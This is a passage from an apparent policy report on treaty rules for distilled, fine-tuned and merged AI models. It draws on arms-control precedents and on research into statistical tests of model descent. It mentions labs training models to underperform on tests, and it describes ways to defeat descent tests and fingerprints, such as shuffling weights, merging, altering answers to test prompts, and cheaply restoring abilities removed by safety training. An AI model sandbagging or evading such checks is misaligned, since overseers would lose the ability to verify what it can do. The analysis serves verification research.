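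Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled 12 listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025. Several others came out after DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain part of this. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone build on them.

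China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a common technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back competitors. Huxiu's *Anthropic指控中国大模型蒸馏* (2026), a commentary that also criticises the Chinese founders, makes the more useful objection that the term "distillation attack" combines three different wrongs: breach of contract, fake accounts and the forwarding of users' requests to Claude. A treaty would need to distinguish between them, because none of them determines what the finished student model can do.

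### Two attempts to legislate

New York's legislature tried to cover student models explicitly. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model made by "knowledge distillation" from such a model, if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. At the prices assumed for Model A, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1/28 of the 10^26 threshold.

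The clause defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one, so it would not cover a student the size of Kimi K3 whose teacher was smaller. It also did not cover a student's own students. Model A could not have counted as a teacher under the clause because its training took less than 10^26 operations.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. SB 53 counts training compute and has no distillation clause, so the rewrite probably removed New York's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

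The U.S. Congress has considered punishing the companies that extract the answers. H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would have the government publish a list of foreign "model extraction attackers". Officials would consider them for the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, and the president could freeze their American assets.

The bill, as introduced in April, defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The queries must also evade access controls, use false credentials or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, the coordination of accounts, and how the timing fits another model's development. Training that complies with the owner's terms is exempt.

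The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's bill tracker (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), urged the government to pass it. A separate bipartisan bill from October would produce federal guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

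H.R. 8283 would not regulate the student model itself. If Moonshot did distil Fable, the bill could penalise Moonshot, but a company that downloaded K3 would have no duty to delete it, test it or report it.

### A clause that covers students

A treaty could go further and define covered models to include "any model trained on the outputs of a covered model". Read literally, this would cover nearly every new language model, because developers train on web pages and people post AI-written text on the web. Suppose an earlier covered chatbot wrote 0.1% of the 8 trillion tokens used to train Model A. That would be 8 billion tokens, or 8 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each, more than twice as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and Moonshot together in February. Model A's developer might not know the text was there.

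The word "outputs" is also hard to apply. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns from its own attempts, and its training data may contain no text written by the teacher. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says MiniMax used Claude to write software for internal use. A treaty would have to cover the grades without covering every model whose engineers had used an AI programming assistant.

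Most student models in these disputes would have several teachers. The advisory lists 12 for DeepSeek, from four American companies. A rule covering any student of a covered model would include DeepSeek's models even if only one of those teachers were covered and it had contributed only a few creative-writing exercises. That teacher's share of the training data would not settle whether the student should be covered, because a thousand answers about nerve agents matter more than a million about poetry.

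A researcher can also lawfully publish a collection of a model's answers, and a company in another country can train on it years later without querying the teacher. If the student is an open-weight model, every model fine-tuned from it would also count as a descendant of the teacher. In its report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that users can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. American businesses could therefore unknowingly hold a model that is covered because of an allegation about its teacher, which they have no way to check.

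### Intent, volume or capability

A narrower clause needs a condition that triggers it. H.R. 8283 uses intent, which excludes accidental training on web text. But *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) notes that the bill relies partly on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. The article suggests requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Both changes would improve a sanctions law but wouldn't help much in a treaty about dangerous models, because a student model trained with the permission of the teacher's developer is just as capable as one trained through fake accounts.

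The number of queries is easier to measure, but only for the company that receives them. A treaty that relied on this number would require China to accept Anthropic's count of Chinese companies' traffic. Customers also divide their queries among thousands of accounts. Even an accurate count is a poor predictor of the result. A threshold of 1 million exchanges would miss the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek and the roughly 800,000 examples that raised the score of DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student model most of the way to R1's.

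The best trigger for duties on a finished student model is its capability. Inspectors would not have to prove which model's answers it was trained on, and weak students would be exempt regardless of how many answers were used to train them. The same test would cover an equally dangerous model trained from scratch, so the definition of a covered model would not need to mention distillation.

Distillation would still justify two supporting duties. Governments could require providers of covered models to watch for bulk extraction and stop it, whether or not the law treats hosted access as an export. They could also require any developer that knowingly trains on a covered model's answers to have the resulting model tested before release. Statistical tests of descent might help catch a developer that concealed such training, but inspectors present during the training run could simply ask to see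 the data.

The MIRI draft would subject training above 10^22 FLOP to inspection. If MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, training a trillion-parameter student on them once would take about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the draft's limit on further training but large enough for inspection. A smaller student would avoid inspection, since training a 32-billion-parameter model once on 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,000 of chip time. The teacher's provider would therefore have the best chance of noticing, while the queries were still coming in.

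## How have other treaties handled converted, destroyed and derived items?

Arms-control negotiators have long had to decide how to treat weapons that a state alters, destroys or converts to harmless use. Other agreements attach duties to anything made from a controlled material, which is closer to the problem of fine-tuned and merged models. Most of these rules rely on physical facts that have no equivalent in a file of weights, but some of their wording can be reused for models.

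### Converting bombers and submarines

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that came into force in 2011, set detailed rules on conversion. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. A launcher could be an underground silo, a launch vehicle or a missile tube in a submarine. A state that had too many could eliminate or convert some of them.

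Elimination meant physical destruction. A state could eliminate a silo by blowing it up, digging it out or filling it with earth and gravel, and then had to leave the site visible to satellites. It could eliminate a missile by launching it, firing its motors on the ground or following a set procedure for destroying it. According to the State Department (2025), the United States eliminated six Minuteman III missiles in 2024: three by test launch, two by ground firing and one by the set procedure.

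A party could keep a converted item but had to make it incapable of launching missiles or carrying nuclear weapons. The treaty's Protocol offered a choice of methods for submarine tubes, such as making the tube too small for a missile or removing parts needed for a launch. On each of its 14 missile submarines, the United States removed the missile-ejecting gas generators from four tubes and bolted the covers shut. Each submarine then carried 20 missiles instead of 24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

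The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only non-nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty*. According to Russia's description of the work, quoted in The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026), technicians removed a switch and a connection box used for nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to block the switch, removed cable connectors and capped the wires.

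The converting state had to use a method that let the other side confirm the result, and had to give a demonstration if the method was unclear. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and some of these inspections were to check conversions.

In February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that the United States had unilaterally stopped counting 56 submarine launchers and 41 bombers after altering them in a way that Russia could not confirm, TASS reported. It also objected that the United States had excluded four missile silos by calling them training silos, and it repeated both complaints in May 2021, according to The New Daily (2021). The United States had declared a total of exactly 800 launchers and bombers, so counting the disputed ones would have put it well over the limit.

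The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking that the tubes stayed disabled. The treaty's text partly supported both governments. Russia had a right to confirm the result, but the treaty did not specify what would follow if Russia watched a demonstration and remained unconvinced. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes the treaty's provisions as "far less demanding" than those of its predecessor, START I, and as giving both sides more flexibility in how they cut their forces.

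Russia's worry about reversal looks reasonable in hindsight. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the American assurance about inspectors was worth little for almost six years. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reports an estimate for about 30 bombers, or $150,000 each. An official called the work "relatively easy", though it would take until 2029 to finish.

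New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that neither side had any obligations left under it. Five days later, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines, although TRT World described reactivating the disabled launch tubes as only an option. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised to discuss nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there were still no negotiations on new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

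Safety training has the same weakness as a launch tube that has been bolted shut: the dangerous ability remains, and the holder can restore it cheaply. A treaty on models could borrow the rule that the other side must be able to confirm a conversion, but it should also name a body to settle disputes. The comparison fails for copies. A developer can convert one copy of Model A, show it to inspectors and keep the original on another disk, whereas rewiring a B-52 left the United States with one fewer nuclear bomber until somebody rewired it back. Nuclear-capable B-52s also carry antennas visible from outside, as The War Zone notes.

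New START also stopped counting a type of missile once its owner had eliminated or converted every launcher of a type intended for it, according to Atomwaffen A-Z's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. This made sense because a missile is useless without a launcher that fits. The equivalent of launchers for Model A is chips, but these can run almost any other model too, so no government would give them all up to retire one model.

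START I's negotiators agreed not to count three specific Soviet Bison bombers, which engineers had rebuilt to carry oversized cargo, toward the treaty's totals, according to the treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists. A treaty on models could similarly exempt particular files by listing their hashes. Hashes are a poor way to prohibit a model, but they suit an exemption because anyone who alters the file loses the exemption.

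### When a changed missile became a new type

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, let each side test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States never ratified it, but Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviet Union did. Both sides wanted to modernise their existing missiles, so they had to agree how much a design could change before it counted as a new type.

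START I, signed in 1991, used a similar test with mostly looser thresholds. The figures below come from the SALT II text published by the Federation of American Scientists and from the State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex*. Throw-weight is the weight of what the rocket carries, including warheads, decoys and the device that releases them.

| Feature | Change that made a new type under SALT II | Change that made a new type under START I |
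|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any | Any |
| Type of propellant | Any, between liquid and solid | Any |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more, for the first stage or the missile without its front section |
| Diameter | More than 5% | 5% or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, if the first stage's length also changed by at least 5% |

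A single change, if large enough, made a missile a new type. If a missile weighed 100 tonnes at launch, a 107-tonne version was a new type under SALT II but not under START I. Some reductions in weight did not count under SALT II, for example when a missile carried fewer warheads.

START I compared a missile with every type already declared, so engineers could not evade it by making several small changes in succession. Two successive increases of 9% would take a 100-tonne missile to almost 119 tonnes, past the 10% threshold. SALT II similarly let a state enlarge a missile silo's internal volume by up to 32%, measured from its size on 26 May 1972 or on the day it entered service, whichever was later. A rule on fine-tuning could likewise measure every change from one registered original, which the EU's one-third rule does not clearly do.

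Under SALT II, if either side tested a launcher with a missile that carried several independently targeted warheads, nearly every launcher of that type counted as a launcher of such missiles. This rule suits models even better than missiles, because copies of the same weights are identical, unlike missiles of the same type. If one copy of Model A gave a dangerous test result, every copy could be treated as dangerous.

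START I also addressed the risk that a state would hide a missile's capacity by testing it with a light load. The treaty's *Throw-Weight Protocol* required flight tests of a new type of land-based missile to demonstrate at least the throw-weight it was calculated to deliver over 11,000 kilometres. For some new types, a related rule set the minimum number of warheads by dividing 40% of the throw-weight by the weight of the lightest warhead. A missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 300 kilograms would count as having at least five warheads, even if its owner had tested it with only one.

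A laboratory could similarly hide a model's strength by training it to do badly on tests. Engineers can calculate what a rocket can lift from its size and fuel, but nobody can calculate what a model can do from its number of weights. The nearest substitute, though imperfect, is for testers to tune the model for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

START I required a state to show the other side the first stage and the assembled missile for each new type of missile, according to the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol*. A treaty on AI models could require a similar exhibition, but inspectors would need to run the model.

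Percentage thresholds did not prevent disputes even about missiles. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union introduced the SS-25 and called it a modernised version of an older missile, the SS-13. The Reagan administration called it a prohibited new type because, by American estimates, its throw-weight was more than 5% greater than the SS-13's. The Soviet government disputed how the Americans had calculated the SS-13's throw-weight.

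The percentages themselves would be useless for models. Storing Model A at 4 bits cuts the file by 75% and may barely affect its abilities. Morris and colleagues, however, raised a model's mathematics scores considerably by training only 13 parameters. A percentage change in a test score would be a better measure, but it can also mislead. A model that improves from 90% to 94% on a virology test raises its score by less than 5% but cuts its errors by 40%.

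### Destroying missiles and converting factories

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Workers burned, blew up or crushed the missiles and cut up their launchers while inspectors from the other side watched. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew.

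Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system. The United States rebuilt some of its Pershing II warheads as bombs. A duty to delete Model A would leave a similar gap if the developer could keep the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The drafter should therefore list everything that must be deleted. Even then, the developer's engineers would remember much of what they had learned.

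A total ban also made violations easier to recognise. After 1991, a single Soviet SS-20 missile found outside a museum would have been evidence of a breach, even if inspectors did not know how many others existed. A ban on possessing Model A would likewise make any copy found evidence of a breach. The comparison fails for destruction, because crushing a missile eliminates it, but deleting one copy of Model A does not prove that the others are gone.

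The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but let the Soviet Union go on making the SS-25, which had a similar first stage. The United States could therefore keep a permanent team of inspectors at the gates of the Votkinsk factory to check what came out. A treaty that allowed some descendants of Model A and banned others could station inspectors at the data centres where they are trained. The inspectors would miss fine-tuning small enough to do elsewhere.

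The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most useful rules on conversion. States normally had to destroy factories that had made chemical weapons, but in exceptional cases they could ask the convention's other members for permission to convert one to peaceful production. A state that converted a factory had to destroy its specialised equipment and let inspectors in for ten years afterwards. States declared 97 factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

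The convention requires a converted factory to be "not more capable of being reconverted" than an ordinary peaceful plant that does not handle the most dangerous listed chemicals. It does not require reconversion to be impossible, since almost any chemical plant could make weapons after enough work. Comparing with what already exists is also a realistic way to judge an AI model, since someone could always train it further.

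### Nuclear material that carries its obligations with it

Countries that export uranium or reactors do so on condition that the buyer uses them peacefully, accepts inspections and asks permission before sending the material to another country. American law requires US nuclear cooperation agreements to extend such conditions to material "produced through the use of" American supplies. If American uranium fuels a reactor, the plutonium that forms in the fuel is subject to these conditions, even though the United States exported only the uranium.

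India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully and described the explosion as peaceful. Nuclear exporters responded with stricter rules, including an explicit ban on using their supplies for any nuclear explosion.

Power stations mix material from several suppliers, and nobody can tell afterwards which atoms came from where. Accountants deal with this through two conventions, which Australia, a large uranium exporter, applies to its own material:

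- *Equivalence* treats atoms of the same kind as interchangeable. If a plant mixes 10 tonnes of Australian uranium into a larger stock of the same quality, Australia's conditions apply to any 10 tonnes of the mixture. The plant cannot substitute lower-quality material.
- *Proportionality* divides whatever the mixture produces. If a reactor's fuel contains 20 tonnes of Australian uranium and 60 tonnes from elsewhere, Australia's conditions apply to a quarter of the plutonium. If the reactor makes 800 kilograms, that is 200 kilograms.

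The same kilogram of uranium can be subject to several countries' conditions at once, for example if one country mined it and another enriched it. A model merged from two covered parent models could likewise be subject to the obligations attached to both.

The arithmetic of nuclear accounting does not work for AI models. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and the shares add up to the total, but nobody can measure Model A's share of a merged model. Nuclear accounts also balance because a kilogram that moves from Japan to France is no longer in Japan, whereas a model can be copied to France and remain in Japan.

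Equivalence also fails for AI models, because different models aren't interchangeable. A power company can swap the labels on two identical batches of uranium without making anyone less safe, but swapping the labels on Model A and a weak translation model would free Model A, the dangerous one, from its treaty obligations.

The phrase "produced through the use of" would also need narrowing, because millions of people can use a chatbot, while very few facilities can turn uranium into plutonium. Applied literally to Model A, the phrase would cover every student model, every program Model A helped to write and perhaps every patent application it helped to write.

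The rule for ending inspections is a more useful one to borrow. Under the standard agreement that the International Atomic Energy Agency has used since the early 1970s, inspections of material end when it has been consumed, has been diluted so far that it is no longer usable for nuclear purposes, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". The agency judges whether anyone could get the material back, and sets no percentage below which a mixture stops mattering.

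Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies need not declare mixtures that contain 30% or less of certain less dangerous listed chemicals. A fixed percentage works there because chemists can measure the concentration in a laboratory, but recoverability is the better test for merged models.

### Genetic resources that became data

The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 covers research on the genetic and biochemical make-up of plants, animals and microbes. A company that wants to look for drugs in a Brazilian frog's skin may need Brazil's consent and has to agree on terms for sharing the benefits, including those from later products.

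The Nagoya Protocol defines a derivative as a naturally occurring biochemical compound that results from an organism's genes or metabolism, even if the compound contains no genes. A painkilling molecule from a frog's skin would qualify. This definition is a helpful precedent for distillation, where the student model contains none of the teacher's weights. But the negotiators defined "derivative" without using the word in the articles that impose the main duties, so governments disagree about how far those duties apply to derivatives. EU guidance covers research on a derivative only if there is some continuity with access to the organism it came from. To avoid the same disagreement, a treaty on models would need to use the word in the articles that impose its duties.

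The protocol was harder to apply to sequence data. Biologists read an organism's DNA, store the order of its chemical letters in a file and post the file in a free public database. A laboratory elsewhere can download the file and make the DNA without receiving a sample. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence within days.

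Countries with diverse wildlife objected that companies could use digital files of genetic sequences to avoid sharing benefits. Many scientists and richer countries replied that attaching conditions to each sequence would ruin the open databases that research depends on. Diplomats could not agree on how to define the files, so they kept "digital sequence information" as a placeholder term.

In 2022, the parties to the protocol's parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, acknowledged that tracking every sequence was impractical and agreed to set up a shared fund. Two years later, they decided that large companies in industries that use sequence data, such as drugs and cosmetics, should pay the fund 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, regardless of which sequences they had used. The decision did not make payment compulsory, though governments can do so in national law.

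Published weights resemble published sequences, and a treaty could likewise give up on tracing each descendant and place duties on large, identifiable users and hosts. It could require a cloud company to watch for dangerous uses of any model on its servers, whatever the model's ancestry. The fund works because its purpose is to share money, so a late payment from a company that used a sequence without permission still does some good. But money from a cloud company would not undo an attack planned with Model A.

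### Rules for Model A and its descendants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for converted models because its comparison takes into account how hard it would be to undo the conversion. New START's rules concern whether a launcher works in its present state, and the missile percentages measure how much a design has changed.

Suppose Model A fails a worst-case test in virology, and its developer tries to remove that knowledge from a new version. Inspectors could estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to make the new version dangerous again, and compare that with the cost of making an ordinary model not covered by the treaty equally dangerous. If it would cost $50,000 for the converted version and $2 million for the ordinary model, the conversion would fail. If both would cost about $2 million, releasing the converted version would give an attacker little that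 was not already available.

The original weights would stay covered even if the converted version passed, because Model A, unlike a factory, has a backup copy. The developer should keep the converted version on its own servers for a trial period, since inspectors could not demand ten years of access to a file that anyone can download. The ordinary model used for comparison should stay fixed, or the standard would loosen each time a stronger model came out.

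The nuclear supply conditions fit descendants best. Under them, a duty passes to new material because of how it was made, without proof that it is dangerous, and ends when the dangerous part is beyond practical recovery. A treaty could apply Model A's duties to every model made by altering or merging its weights, until tests showed that the dangerous ability was practicably irrecoverable. The patent-drafting version would carry those duties from the day it was finished. So would a merged model with 1% of Model A in the blend, and nobody would need to calculate shares. Student models would still come under the treaty only if they were dangerous themselves.

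Conditions on nuclear sales work because buyers know what they have received and from whom. A company that licenses Model A's weights could sign a similar contract and pass the conditions on to its own customers. But someone who downloads a renamed derivative from a public website has not signed a contract and may not know which model it came from. The settlement on sequence data is therefore a more realistic guide for published models.

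## How could duties follow descent, and could descent be proved?

Many models, unlike uranium, come with no paperwork recording their origin. Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name the model they started from, but it is optional and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the site's models have no documented parentage. If Model A's duties are to extend to its descendants, a treaty has to define descent and provide a way to prove it when a model's holder won't admit it.

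### Drafting a lineage clause

The simplest clause lists the original models by name and covers all their descendants. Everyone can see which originals are listed, but the parties have to agree on each addition. The clause also has to define "descendant". The definition can name methods of derivation, such as further training, merging and quantisation, but it also needs some general wording because engineers keep inventing new methods.

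A limit on generations would exempt distant descendants but would be easy to abuse. If the treaty exempted everything after the third generation, a holder could escape its duties by running four trivial rounds of fine-tuning, each costing less than $1,000. A limit based on the degree of change has the same problem as the compute thresholds already described, because some of the most dangerous changes are tiny.

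Licences can also pass duties from one holder to the next. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Meta requires companies that use Llama 3 in a product to acknowledge it publicly. But a licence depends on the developer to enforce it.

Finally, a treaty could presume descent and let the holder rebut it. This puts the burden on the person who knows how the model was made, but it would be unfair to small companies with poor records if a mere accusation were enough to trigger it. A clause that combines the better options might read:

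1. Each party shall apply the duties in this treaty to every model listed in the annex and to every descendant of a listed model.
2. A descendant is any model that someone made, in one or more steps, by altering, compressing or adding to the weights of a listed model, or by combining them with other weights.
3. If a test approved by the parties indicates descent, the parties shall treat the model as a descendant unless its holder shows otherwise from training records.
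4. A holder who had no reason to know of the descent breaches no duty until a party notifies them of it.
5. The duties end when the parties agree that the ability for which they listed the original is practicably irrecoverable from the descendant.

If the annex lists Model A, paragraph 2 covers the patent-drafting version, anything fine-tuned from that version, and any model made by merging Model A with others. It does not cover a student model trained only on Model A's answers, because the developer did not use Model A's weights. But if a developer removes layers from Model A and then trains the smaller model on Model A's answers, the result is a descendant because it was built from Model A's weights.

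### What the tests ask

Each test of descent starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are unrelated. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if the null hypothesis is true. With a p-value of 0.01, one unrelated model in a hundred would look at least this similar by chance.

| Type of test | Null hypothesis | What the tester needs from the original | What the tester needs from the suspect |
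|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The two models began from independent random weights | Weights | Weights |
| Behaviour | The models' answers agree no more than those of unrelated models | Answers, and sometimes token probabilities | Answers |
| Training order | The suspect has no connection with the order of the original's training data | A record of that order | Token probabilities, or estimates of them from answers |
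| Planted mark | The suspect shows the secret mark no more than an unmarked model would | The secret, planted in advance | Usually answers |

The choice of null hypothesis decides who benefits from weak evidence. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) starts from the assumption that a provider is running the model it declared, so weak evidence does not reject the declaration. If a treaty used that test to prove descent, it would treat a failure to find a difference as proof of a match.

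### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of descent that relies on the order of the units in a layer, which is arbitrary when training begins. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. If the models are unrelated, the order of the pairs is random. With only ten units, unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

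The researchers tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for a computer's standard number format. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its base model's training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data with the same recipe but from different random weights, and the test correctly found no relationship.

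A holder can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that pairs the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights. A holder would have to shuffle both sets together to keep the model working, so the two pairings still agree if the models are related. This version still identified related models after the researchers replaced a whole layer with a newly trained one. Its false-alarm rate looked right on 141 unrelated pairs but isn't mathematically guaranteed.

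Other methods vary widely in how well they detect related models. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five on one benchmark. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the weakest found 37% of the related models and their own found all of them, though they warn that some combinations of disguises might still evade it. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) used only 29 pairs of models. It reports similarity scores of at least 0.97 for ordinary related pairs, at least 0.91 after changes such as pruning (deleting some of the weights) and quantisation, and at most 0.23 for unrelated pairs.

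Tests on weights can also recover each parent model's share in a merged model. In the earlier example, one weight was 0.56 in the patent-drafting version, 0.42 in the chemistry version and 0.49 in their merger. If s is the patent version's share, then 0.56s + 0.42(1 − s) = 0.49, so s is one half. Bin Adil and Aamir solve the same kind of equation over about half a million sampled weights. For a merged model whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%.

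The largest error there was 1.1 percentage points, so a 1% share of Model A could go unnoticed. The method also needs a list of possible parents, and if the true parent is missing, the calculation may identify a more distant ancestor instead. The tool also found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48, although its parent was on the list.

None of these methods can detect distillation from answers alone. Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent, which fits the sample clause.

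### Comparing answers and training order

An inspector often has no access to a suspect model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers instead, and reports more than 90% precision (the share of flagged pairs that were truly related) and 80% recall (the share of related pairs that were flagged). That is accurate enough to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to accuse a government.

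The operator of the suspect model can also interfere with the test. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that nobody has adapted the model or its interface to detect the test questions or alter the answers, but a state hiding a violation might well do so. Similar behaviour also doesn't prove descent. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative.

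Kuditipudi and colleagues' test looks for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. The effect of each training example fades as training continues, so a descendant of Model A should predict text from late in Model A's training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, so an unrelated model should show no such pattern.

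The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases. Some of the versions were averages of several fine-tuned models, so the traces can survive at least that kind of merging. The test largely failed on three small models, but they had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also produced strong evidence that the published documentation of one Pythia model names the wrong training dataset.

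Extended further training makes the traces fainter. After another 2.3 trillion tokens, the researchers could still get a p-value below 10^-4, but they needed 256 million tokens of queries, which a provider would probably notice. A student model that never saw the original training data would probably carry little trace of that data's order.

The test also relies on the accuser's honesty. An accuser could sort documents by how well the suspect model predicts them, then claim that the original model was trained on them in that order. To rule this out, the original's developer would have to deposit a hash of the true order before any dispute began.

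### Marks planted in advance

A developer can train a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, and later try the prompt on a suspect model. Whether this planted fingerprint survives changes to the model depends on the type of fingerprint and the kind of change. *KinGuard* (2026) found that light fine-tuning erased one older type and made another unreliable, and that merging quickly erased both. Its own fingerprint, a body of invented knowledge instead of one secret phrase, survived merging almost intact. *EverTracer* (2025) found that one of the older types held up fairly well when someone deleted part of the weights, but much less well under merging.

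A newer design spreads a coded message across many answers. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), nearly all of the message survived fine-tuning, and 97% to 100% survived quantisation to 4 bits.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a way to detect distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. The teacher slightly favours words that would push a student towards a detectable pattern, which somewhat lowers the quality of its answers. The pattern could help to expose a developer that hid its training on a covered model's answers.

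Planted marks can help an honest developer trace a stolen model, but they are much less useful against a government that secretly modifies its own listed model, because its laboratory would have planted the mark and would know how to look for it. Proving descent can also mean revealing the secret used to detect the mark, after which other holders of the model can try to remove the mark. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust.

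Safety training leaves an identifying mark in a model without anyone adding one. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns associated with refusals. After attacks on a model's safety training, its similarity to the original fell to about 0.5, but unrelated families scored close to zero. This helps because descendants with weakened refusals are among the most important to find under a treaty.

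### The dispute over Pangu

The Chinese company Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights in each attention layer were spread around their average, which gives a curve from a model's first layer to its last. The curves for Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The paper also showed that the curves stayed similar when Alibaba converted a smaller Qwen model into a mixture-of-experts model, and it accused Huawei of making Pangu the same way.

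zhangxinyue (2025) reports that critics also found a copyright notice for Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said that it followed open-source licences and clearly marked borrowed code. The notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but does not show that it reused the model's weights. The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found that an archived copy remained.

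The correlation is real evidence, since this type of score classified 99.6% of cases correctly in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But it doesn't give the probability of a false alarm, and the accusers' own figures for pairs of Qwen models reached 0.9. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) later compared unrelated models with models of different sizes from the same series, and found that the two groups overlapped considerably on this type of score. A high score might therefore reflect a similar design or training recipe.

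If Pangu had been subject to a treaty, the evidence would have justified asking Huawei for its training records, but not declaring a violation. Both models' weights were public, and Zhu and colleagues had published their shuffle-resistant test that February. But there was no neutral laboratory that both companies had agreed to trust.

### Training records

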